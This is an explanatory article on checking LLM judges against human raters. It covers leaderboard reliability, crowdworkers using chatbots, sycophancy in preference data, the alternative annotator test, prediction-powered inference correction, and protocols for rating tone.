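In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that keeps only its best score benefits from such noise.

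The two sides also disagree about how much testing many versions helps. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

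New votes remove luck from a model's score, but no number of them will remove a real advantage that comes from designing the model to please voters. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores.

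Llama 4 had this kind of advantage. Meta entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in the Arena without making this clear, according to an LMArena statement reproduced by Willison. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. The Decoder, in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version that Meta released to the public later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that the company's Llama 4 benchmark results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

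The voters may have sincerely preferred the customised version, but people reading the leaderboard got a false impression of the model they could download. Replacing the voters with an LLM judge wouldn't prevent this, since AlpacaEval's judge gave models higher scores when they were told to write more. A developer choosing among its own versions can at least retest the winner with new raters and report only the second score.

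### Does the average describe anyone?

A fairly compiled leaderboard can also be a poor guide for a particular user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using a Bradley-Terry regression. They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users.

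That conclusion needs much more data per person. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes, and the average user had asked 59 different questions. With 60 votes spread over 20 models, each model appears in about six matches. Suppose everyone had the same tastes and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. Six matches would measure each rating with an error of about 140 points, so one person's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ones. With 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.4. Much of the apparent disagreement in the Elo results could therefore be noise.

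The figure of 0.04 is even harder to trust, because it comes from the same votes that gave 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues think the regression is more sensitive to individual preferences. The regression may instead be unstable with so few matches, since a model that has won all its matches has no finite best-fitting strength.

They also predicted users' rankings from the topics and style of their questions, with errors 12% to 35% smaller than if they had used the average ranking. This is limited evidence of real differences between users, because they tested the predictions on only 18 people and had used the same 18 to choose the best design for the predictor. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves gave similar rankings.

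Averaging also can't remove errors that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same strain may all change what they reward in the same way. They would still agree with each other, so the usual agreement checks wouldn't detect the change. This is a hypothesis, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason to record raters' working conditions.

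### Human ratings that come from a chatbot

Some human ratings may not be human at all. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written responses, 44 had noticed some that came from LLMs. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have been better at spotting them or may just have run more studies. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

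The most common signs of LLM use were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work. Of the 44 researchers, 31 had taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste. This doesn't show how often precautions work, because the 44 don't include researchers who took precautions and saw no LLM use. Six of the 44 kept suspected LLM responses in their data without treating them differently.

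The survey covers written responses, and it isn't clear how many people ask a chatbot which of two answers to click. Doing so would be harder to detect, since a click has no writing style. It would also be especially harmful when researchers use the ratings to validate an LLM judge, because they would partly be comparing one language model with another.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers openly showed LLM suggestions to some of 410 crowdworkers who were labelling subjective material. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers then used these labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore collect the human ratings before anyone sees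 the judge's.

### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

A crowdworker's own claim to expertise isn't enough to make their answers reliable, even though using experts is the usual remedy for unreliable crowdworkers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93. The same number of answers from local students cost $69, and the students were more accurate than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

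*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 165 American crowdworkers agreed with the human coders from published studies less than LLMs did. One judge also got very different results with Narayanan's expert panel than with the crowd panel, so a developer should test raters from either group on a few items with known answers before relying on them.

Asking about tone and correctness separately helps in some cases. Surge AI's question about sycophancy revealed a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 that a single preference vote would have hidden. But separate questions didn't significantly help Wu and Aji's crowdworkers judge correctness.

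The way researchers collect ratings may even determine whether people seem to like sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences. The Chatbot Arena votes came from users asking their own questions. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers.

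An LLM grader scored how much each answer validated the user's claims, and it matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
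| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

People's overall preference for validation was weak, and some of it was a preference for answers that agreed with true claims. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Arena voters clearly favoured answers that took the user's side, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that didn't. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so differences in raters and instructions may not explain the whole gap.

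Developers therefore need different raters for different questions. The person who received an answer can say whether it pleased them, but judging whether it was true or good for them requires someone who can check the facts and has no stake in the verdict.

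## How can a small set of human ratings check and correct a judge?

Careful human ratings are expensive, so a developer may have only a few hundred to compare with thousands from a judge. A few hundred can be enough to decide whether the judge is an acceptable substitute for a human rater and to correct its average score. Whether they are enough depends on which answers the developer picks and on whether the raters grade them before seeing the judge's verdicts.

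### Which answers to label

Estimating how often a model's answers are acceptable should start with a random sample. If people pass a share p of n answers, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 answers and a pass rate of 73%, that is about 2.2 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 answers.

Random samples are less useful for testing whether a judge recognises bad answers, because they may contain few of them. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will include about ten bad ones. Google warned in October 2026 guidance that a lenient judge can look accurate on such a sample, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

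A developer can have people label extra answers that were close calls or that two judges disagreed about, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose two judges grade 10,000 answers and disagree on 1,000. People label 200 of the disputed answers and fail half of them, then label 200 of the others and fail 4%. They fail 27% of the 400 answers overall, but disputed answers make up half of that sample and only a tenth of the full set. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 4% = 8.6%. The standard error is 1.3 points, only slightly better than the 1.4 points from a random sample of 400. But the developer gets 108 bad answers to study, compared with about 34 from a random sample.

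The 200 undisputed answers can't be skipped, because two judges can make the same mistake, as they did with the AI tutors.

### Who should label them, and with what instructions

Advice differs on how many people to use. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends first finding one principal domain expert, then testing the judge against that person. This gives the judge a single clear standard, but nobody can tell the expert's sound judgements from their quirks, which matters a good deal for tone. Three or more raters per answer make it possible to measure how much people differ.

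If raters differ a lot, the instructions may be at fault. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives the example of two designers rating whether something is "playful", where one means creative language and the other means bright colours. It recommends refining the rubric until experts agree, and only then giving it to the judge. This is sensible when a word is vague, but it would be a mistake to keep refining until raters stop reporting real differences in taste, since some users will find a reply patronising that others find kind.

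The judge should get the same instructions as the human raters, because the instructions can greatly affect how well the two agree. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate the toxicity of replies from shopping chatbots. With a short rubric, the agreement between Qwen 3.5 9B and people was −0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, much worse than chance. With the longer guideline that the human raters had used, it was 0.76. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had partly reversed the scale, a fault that a few dozen human labels would be enough to expose. More detail doesn't always help, though, since the longer guideline had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalisation.

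Developers also need to set aside some human labels for testing. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* advises adjusting the prompt until the judge's verdicts match people's, then testing it on new inputs. Agreement on the examples used for adjustment will overstate how well the judge matches people on new inputs. The FIGS judge's agreement similarly fell when it moved to held-out conversations.

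### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

Agreement figures don't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 answers, and it works by comparing the judge with each rater in turn:

1. Set one rater aside. For each answer, calculate how well that rater's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and how well the judge's label matches them.
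2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, ρᶠ, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge, ρʰ. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge is good enough compared with this rater, allowing for the rater's higher cost.
4. Repeat for every rater, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
5. Work out the winning rate, ω, which is the share of raters against whom the judge succeeded. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

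Step 3 tests the null hypothesis ρᶠ ≤ ρʰ − ε, and the judge succeeds if the test rejects it in favour of ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε. The cost parameter ε allows for the judge being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

The choice of ε can decide whether a judge passes. In an invented example with 100 answers, a rater matches the others better than the judge does on 20, the judge does better on 12, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, ρʰ is 0.88 and ρᶠ is 0.80. The test statistic is the gap of 0.08 minus ε, divided by a standard error of about 0.056. With ε at 0.2, the statistic is −2.1, which is significant at the 5% level, and the judge passes if the other raters' results are similar. With ε at 0.1, it is −0.4, which is not significant, and the judge fails.

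A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Passing means the judge is good enough given its lower cost, and the researcher decides how much allowance to make for that cost by setting ε. In Calderon and colleagues' own data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values give the judge the most leeway against experts, who often do the work where mistakes are most serious. But Calderon and colleagues accept any value a researcher can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason, so a developer checking medical advice could reasonably choose a smaller ε.

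They tried the test with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples. Two of the models couldn't process the images in the last two datasets.

| Task | Human raters | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the relationship between two words (WAX) | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Rating emotional support for queer teenagers (LGBTeen) | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
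| Comparing chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Identifying how articles frame climate change (Framing) | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant (CEBaB-A) | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Rating summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Rating the quality of prompts (10K Prompts) | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
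| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews (CEBaB-S) | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Scoring features of skin lesions (Lesion) | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes (KiloGram) | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Adding four examples with human labels to the prompt helped nearly every judge, and two judges then passed on SummEval. MT-Bench, which popularized LLM judging, was the only dataset where no judge passed with any prompt. This doesn't prove that the judges were worse than people, because each conversation pair had only about two raters, who agreed 66% of the time, and judges rarely pass the test when the human ratings are so few and noisy.

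Results also varied within a dataset. On emotional support, every model rated sensitivity well, but all of them failed on four of the other nine qualities, often ones that needed more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. Judges should therefore be tested separately on tone, warmth and accuracy.

The test can mislead when most ratings are the same, as in SummEval. People gave 89% of its summaries the top mark for consistency, and Mistral 7B gave top marks just as often. Mistral, the weakest model there, therefore matched people best by the test's measure, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. Kappa guards against the same problem, and Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of their test for such lopsided ratings.

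No version of the test measures whether the raters were right. A developer could help a judge pass by comparing it with careless people, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed. They also describe an adjustment for subjective tasks that gives minority opinions more influence, because one sensitive rater may be the only person to notice that a remark is offensive. One rater could easily be the only person to notice a condescending reply, too.

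### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails this test may still be useful. If it passes too many answers, and a small sample shows by how much, the developer can subtract the error. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method takes the judge's average on all N answers and adds the mean difference between people and the judge on the n labelled ones:

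corrected rate = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Jᵢ)

Here J is the judge's verdict and H is the human rater's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first sum covers every answer, and the second covers only those that humans labelled.

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. People also label a random 400 of these answers and pass 73% of them, while the judge passes 81%. In 12% of the 400, only the judge passes the answer, and in 4%, only the person does. The judge's pass rate is therefore 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points higher than people's. Subtracting this difference from the judge's rate on all 10,000 answers gives a corrected rate of 82 − 8 = 74%.

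The standard error has one part for each sum:

SE = √(var(H − J)/n + var(J)/N)

The variance of the difference is 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08² = 0.154, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. Dividing the first by 400 and the second by 10,000, adding the results, and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. The human labels alone would have given 73% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Reaching 2.0 points with human labels alone would have required about 494 labels instead of 400, or 24% more.

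So the 10,000 judge verdicts were worth about 94 human ones. A refinement called PPI++ does better by giving the judge less weight when it is less accurate. In this example, it would count the judge's verdicts at about 0.62 of full weight, giving a corrected rate of 73.6% with a standard error of 1.8 points. Collecting about 45% more human labels would give the same precision.

The larger benefit is that the correction removes an eight-point bias, which collecting more verdicts from the judge would not have done. But it removes the bias only relative to the human labels, so any bias the raters share will remain.

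Comparing two model versions takes even more labels. If a developer corrects each version's scores separately, using 400 labels for each, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a gap of less than about 5.5 points could be chance.

Labelling every new version is tedious, and it is tempting to measure a judge's errors once and reuse them. In the example, the judge passes 95% of the answers people consider good and 44% of the ones they consider bad. If those rates hold for another model, its true pass rate is

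(judge's pass rate − 0.44) / (0.95 − 0.44)

*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, uses this general approach of modelling each judge's bias. It reports that, with five human-labelled datasets for calibration, the method's largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

A change of style could make this correction wrong. Suppose the next version is no better, so people would still pass 74% of its answers, but its warmer tone leads the judge to pass 60% of the bad ones. The judge's pass rate rises to about 85.5%, which the formula corrects to roughly 82%. The developer would see an eight-point improvement even though people would rate the answers no higher. Collecting new human labels for each release, even only a few hundred, avoids this.

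### How much labelling can a judge save?

However many answers a judge grades, it can multiply the value of each human label by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the worked example, r² is 0.32, so the multiplier is at most 1.47.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller.

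We can see where the limit comes from by considering answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge also marks 90% of the answers correctly. The most helpful such judge would catch every wrong answer, and its only mistakes would be failing right ones. It would fail 20% of the answers, half of them right. This gives an r² of 0.44 and a multiplier of 1.8. If the model and the judge are each right a share p of the time, the multiplier is at most 2p, so it can't exceed 2.

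The limit applies when the goal is to estimate a model's average score, human labels count as the truth, and the judge is no more accurate at grading than the model is at answering. This is a realistic concern when an older model grades a new one on difficult questions, but less of one when the judge has an answer key or when faults are easier to spot than to avoid. In the worked example, the judge agreed with people on 84% of the answers and 73% of the model's answers passed, so the limit didn't apply, though the saving was still modest.

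A developer can try to raise r by improving the judge. Janusko and colleagues trained small judges on human ratings, and one of them, Qwen 3.5 9B, then agreed with people more closely than two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, did on bias, toxicity and personalisation. But the training took 9,615 replies with three human ratings each, or nearly 29,000 ratings, so it is an option for a company with a large archive of ratings. The judge would also learn any bad habits the raters shared.

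### Sending uncertain answers to people

Correcting an average doesn't fix the judge's mistakes on individual answers. If those mistakes matter, people can grade the answers where the judge's verdict is uncertain. One way to find these answers is to run the judge several times, or run several judges, and see where the verdicts differ.

Suppose five runs of a judge agree on 8,500 of 10,000 answers and split on the other 1,500. In a human-labelled sample from each group, the judge matches people 93% of the time when the runs agree and 60% when they split. Sending the 1,500 split answers to people raises overall accuracy from 88% to 94%, but leaves 595 mistakes among the unanimous verdicts, about as many as the 600 that people fixed. Because a judge can be consistently wrong, people should keep checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts too.

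A judge can also flag too much for people to review. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses judges to check its products' output for safety, tone, teaching value and structure. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were real problems, so analysts were spending their time on false alarms. The company softened its rubrics, chose a suitable model for each of its 21 judges, and flagged a reply only when it failed every repeated run. The share of flags that were real problems rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures.

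Egregious failures are easy to catch, so requiring every run of a judge to flag a problem suits a team looking for serious harm. But this rule is likely to filter out subtle problems of tone that a single run sometimes catches. If a judge flags a slightly patronising reply 70% of the time, three runs will all flag it only 34% of the time.

Netflix uses a model to write one-sentence explanations of why a member might enjoy a title, and a judge screens several hundred thousand of them a week, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a post on the company's technology blog. Netflix discards any doubtful explanation, which is easy when the sentence is optional and much harder when a user is waiting for a reply. Its experts write difficult cases by hand to test the judge. Its raters record their reasons as well as their verdicts, so that Netflix can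 check whether the judge failed an explanation for the right reason. People re-grade about 300 explanations a week. If the judge has drifted, Netflix adjusts it, and a person has to approve any change to the rubric.

With 300 labels, a drop in agreement from 90% one week to 85% the next would be borderline evidence of a real change. Slow drift would show up only over several weeks. Netflix has published no figures on how well the system works.

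### Two checklists

Norman and colleagues turned their study of 21 judges into a short protocol for use before deployment:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far one position's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Repeat the test at least three times with the model's randomness turned down and stored replies switched off.
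4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the judge's reliability is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

These checks take little work and would catch many poor judges. The last threshold is generous, since the answer in one position could win nearly 60% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2, at about 59%, would meet it. More importantly, a developer could complete all five steps with public benchmarks, without a person reading any of the product's own answers. The protocol is a minimum, as its name (the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol) indicates. Norman and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, so a judge that passed may need testing again months later.

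Google's October guidance overlaps with this. As Lagonsin describes it, a team should first score the same output several times, because large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. It should then compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Finally, it should give each criterion its own judge and have at least two models grade the same output.

There is good support for asking a judge about each criterion separately. In the benchmark *Arena-Hard Auto*, judges score several qualities before giving a verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that the scores for these supposedly different qualities had correlations above 0.93, which makes them close to one score reported several times. Asking about each rule alone also avoids the leniency that Liao and colleagues found with long lists.

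Google suggests that agreement between models can help reveal deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Comparing models this way will reveal a judge that starts to differ from the others, but not a mistake they all make, such as a shared liking for AI prose. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If the errors of five judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging all five reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would.

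### Grade first, then look

The quickest way to collect human labels is to show people the judge's verdict and have them correct it, but they mostly approve it, warns Dietz in the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. Dietz calls this rubber-stamping. People anchor on the first answer they see, especially under time pressure. Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

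Showing raters the judge's verdicts would undermine every method above. Suppose that in the worked example the raters had seen the verdicts and accepted half of the 12% that were wrong passes. The measured difference would shrink from −8 to −2 points, and the correction would give a pass rate of 80% instead of 74%. If the developer then added the approved verdicts to the judge's prompt, some of the judge's own mistakes would be included as correct examples.

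Grading first solves this, but the grading is still hard. Raters struggle to sum up a long answer in one number, and Dietz cites work by Shankar and colleagues showing that people revise their criteria as they read. A pilot batch helps, because raters can grade about 30 answers, discuss what they were looking for, and settle the instructions before starting again on new answers.

Dietz prefers to have experts list the information a good answer must contain, and have a model search for it in thousands of answers. This makes good use of both the experts and the model for checking substance, but it would have passed the gushing answer about the meal-box business.

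### A protocol for style

To check style, people need a form that lets them report something nobody expected. The following procedure combines the methods above for a developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one. None of the studies discussed here tested the whole procedure.

1. **Choose the questions.** Take about 200 from real use, with extra cases where tone matters most, such as requests for advice, bad news and users who are wrong. Have both versions answer each one.
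2. **Hide the source.** Remove the models' names and randomise which answer comes first. Keep the formatting that users would see, but show some pairs as plain text to find out how much of any preference comes from layout.
3. **Choose the raters.** Get at least three people for each pair, including some who use the model often. Have specialists check the facts separately.
4. **Start with an open question.** Before any rating, ask what, if anything, struck the rater as odd or unpleasant about either answer.
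5. **Ask about tone.** Which answer would the rater rather receive? Is either one flattering, cold or condescending? Allow "no difference" as a reply.
6. **Ask about substance on a new page.** Is either answer wrong, incomplete or misleading about how serious something is?
7. **Give the judge the same questions.** Ask them one at a time, in both orders, and keep its verdicts hidden until the human ratings are complete.

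The open question comes first because later questions reveal what the researchers are looking for. Once people have read a question about flattery, they will look for flattery and may stop looking for anything else.

If the rating form includes scores, a scale from 0 to 5 is a reasonable default. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. Overall, people and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 one, though the best scale varied by task.

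Each rater should also read many answers from the same model. If the new version has an irritating habit, such as a pet phrase, in 2% of its answers, someone who reads 30 answers has a 12% chance of seeing it at least twice, and someone who reads 100 has a 60% chance. Giving a few pairs to each person in a large crowd would be faster, but hardly anyone would see the phrase often enough to mention it.

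The developer then compares the judge with the raters separately for each question, using the alternative annotator test or a matched human baseline, and corrects the judge's averages where they are off. A judge may be good enough at rating substance and flattery but poor at recognising condescension, in which case people only need to keep rating condescension.

Someone has to read the raters' comments, because the judge's scores contain nothing to compare them with. If several raters independently make the same complaint, the developer can write a question about it, have people and the judge answer that question on new pairs, and add it to the automatic tests if the judge does well. A single rater's complaint may be a matter of taste, but it may also be the first report of a real problem, as the testers' vague unease about GPT-4o was, so it is worth showing that rater another 50 answers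 before dismissing it.

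## Will human raters still be needed as judges get better?

Checking a new model's style with the procedure above takes several people and a lot of reading, and a developer has to repeat it for each release. Better judges might make this unnecessary. Whether they do depends on why people are involved, and there are four separate arguments for involving them:

- Some qualities depend on how people react or what they value, so only people can supply the standard.
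- A judge that agreed with people on one task, panel or generation of models may not agree with them on the next.
- Judges have much the same training and habits as the models they grade, so they may make the same mistakes.
- People can report a problem that nobody thought to put in a rubric.

The need for human raters also depends on whether they are setting a standard or applying it to each answer. The woman with the meal-box business decides how blunt she wants her advice to be. Once she has explained this, a model might check a thousand answers for bluntness better than she could.

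### Who sets the standard?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, argues that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human preferences. This is true when people judge what they themselves prefer. It is much less true when a crowdworker guesses what another user would like, because a model trained on millions of preferences might guess better. It isn't true at all of judgments about whether an answer is correct or good for the person who likes it. The argument therefore applies to fewer ratings than it seems to, but better models won't weaken it when people are rating their own preferences.

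One could argue that people only need to state their standard once, and a model can apply it from then on. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did roughly this for emotional support. They wrote nine criteria by hand and had LLM judges score about 17,800 conversations from 49 models. One criterion was "advice restraint", which means knowing when not to give advice.

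On that criterion, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale, while its average over all nine criteria fell by only 0.32. Instructing GPT-5 to listen rather than advise raised its score by 3.46 points, though two judges from other companies measured about half that rise. The result fits what some of Surge AI's evaluators complained about, which was that they wanted to vent and got bullet points. Using models to apply a standard that came from people seems to have worked well here.

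A standard can be harder to write down than this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave judges written criteria for essays by people learning English. Human raters had given 36% of their marks at levels 4 and 5, but none of the three main LLM judges gave more than about 4% at those levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the criteria.

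That is a guess, and they rounded halfway averages up, which exaggerates the gap. One judge, Perplexity's Decider, also did well without being given any such conventions. It is a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. In one of its modes, it matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a human rater measured against the others, and nobody has explained why. If unwritten conventions are the problem, sample essays for each level might fix it.

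Even a complete written standard can go out of date. People may like a friendly phrase at first and find it irritating by the hundredth time, but a judge applying the old rubric would still reward it. Developers will therefore have to ask people again from time to time, however well the judge applies the existing standard.

### Is human disagreement a ceiling?

Huang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same subjective tasks. They collect evidence that people disagree too much about qualities like warmth for their ratings to serve as a standard. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45 and point out that raters' identity and culture influence their ratings. On 64 real conversations, their judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with the participants' ratings. If judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, more human ratings would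 seem to add little.

But 0.45 isn't the most a judge could achieve. As with Contreras's ratings, the limit is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is 0.67 for one person's ratings and about 0.94 for the average of ten people's. The ceiling depends on how many ratings the developer buys, so a judge at 0.40 still has a long way to go. (Averaging is the wrong remedy if groups of people really want different things, in which case the developer should compare the judge with each group separately.)

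The same confusion can make a judge seem to have passed the ceiling. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, the average score of three LLM judges correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three people, while individual people correlated at about 0.71 with each other. But averages are easier to match, as He and colleagues showed with their matched baseline. If any two people correlate at 0.71, the average scores of two three-person panels should correlate at about 0.88, so another three people would probably have agreed with the first three more closely than the judges did.

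Some one-to-one comparisons support the objection better. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with individual people almost as well as those people agreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch could compare judges with human raters on six sets of graded ratings. On four of them, the judges agreed with the labels at least as well as a typical rater agreed with the other raters. For tasks like these, a developer could reasonably use a judge for routine grading.

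Low agreement among people is a poor reason to stop asking them, though. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy pilot study in which seven raters, some human and some LLMs, labeled 90 items. Kappa was only 0.17 between people, and the main LLM judge agreed with the expert slightly better than another person did. Kappa was 0.60 between two frontier models from different companies. Checking only the models' agreement would have made the labels seem more than three times as reliable as the human comparison suggested.

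Huang and colleagues rely partly on this kind of evidence. In place of human ratings, they offer three checks: different judges rank the models similarly, the main findings hold with other judges, and the scores rank models in their known order of capability. Judges that share a preference for a certain kind of reply could pass all three. On the real conversations, four judges' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.85 with each other, but at 0.40 with the participants' ratings. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a human study with the same rubric.

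People don't always disagree, either, as Tiwari's nine closely matched raters showed.

### Old judges and new models

Even with current models, a judge that is valid on one task may not be valid on another. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges, matched the human labels on 14% of the essay marks, while a human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. On answers to everyday questions, Luna matched 72% of the labels and a human rater matched 55%. A developer who had tested Luna only on the everyday questions would have thought it better than a human rater.

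Even that success is doubtful. ChatGPT had written some of the answers and Reddit users the rest, and a rule based only on who wrote each answer would have matched 68% of the labels. Luna may have judged the answers well, or it may mostly have preferred ChatGPT's. The choice of panel can matter just as much. Narayanan found that one judge did decently when measured against experts but very badly when measured against crowdworkers.

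LLM judges can also misgrade new models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. This judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

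In an invented example, a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, an older model 60% and a newer model 90%. The judge gets every question right that the older model does, and the newer model gets every question right that the judge does. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own, and when the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge would then score the older model at 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 72% and the newer one at 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 86%, so a 30-point improvement would look like a 14-point one.

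A developer can sometimes use a judge stronger than the model being graded, but not when that model is the strongest available. Dorner and colleagues' limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed also applies in that case.

More capable judges will probably transfer better between tasks, so developers may need to recheck them less often. Developers will still need to test a judge on new tasks, because its own scores can't show that it is accurate there. They can do this without human raters if the task has an answer key. Tone has no answer key, so testing a judge on it will still require a small sample of human ratings, even if the judge nearly always passes.

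### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using judges from several companies should help if their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 open models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

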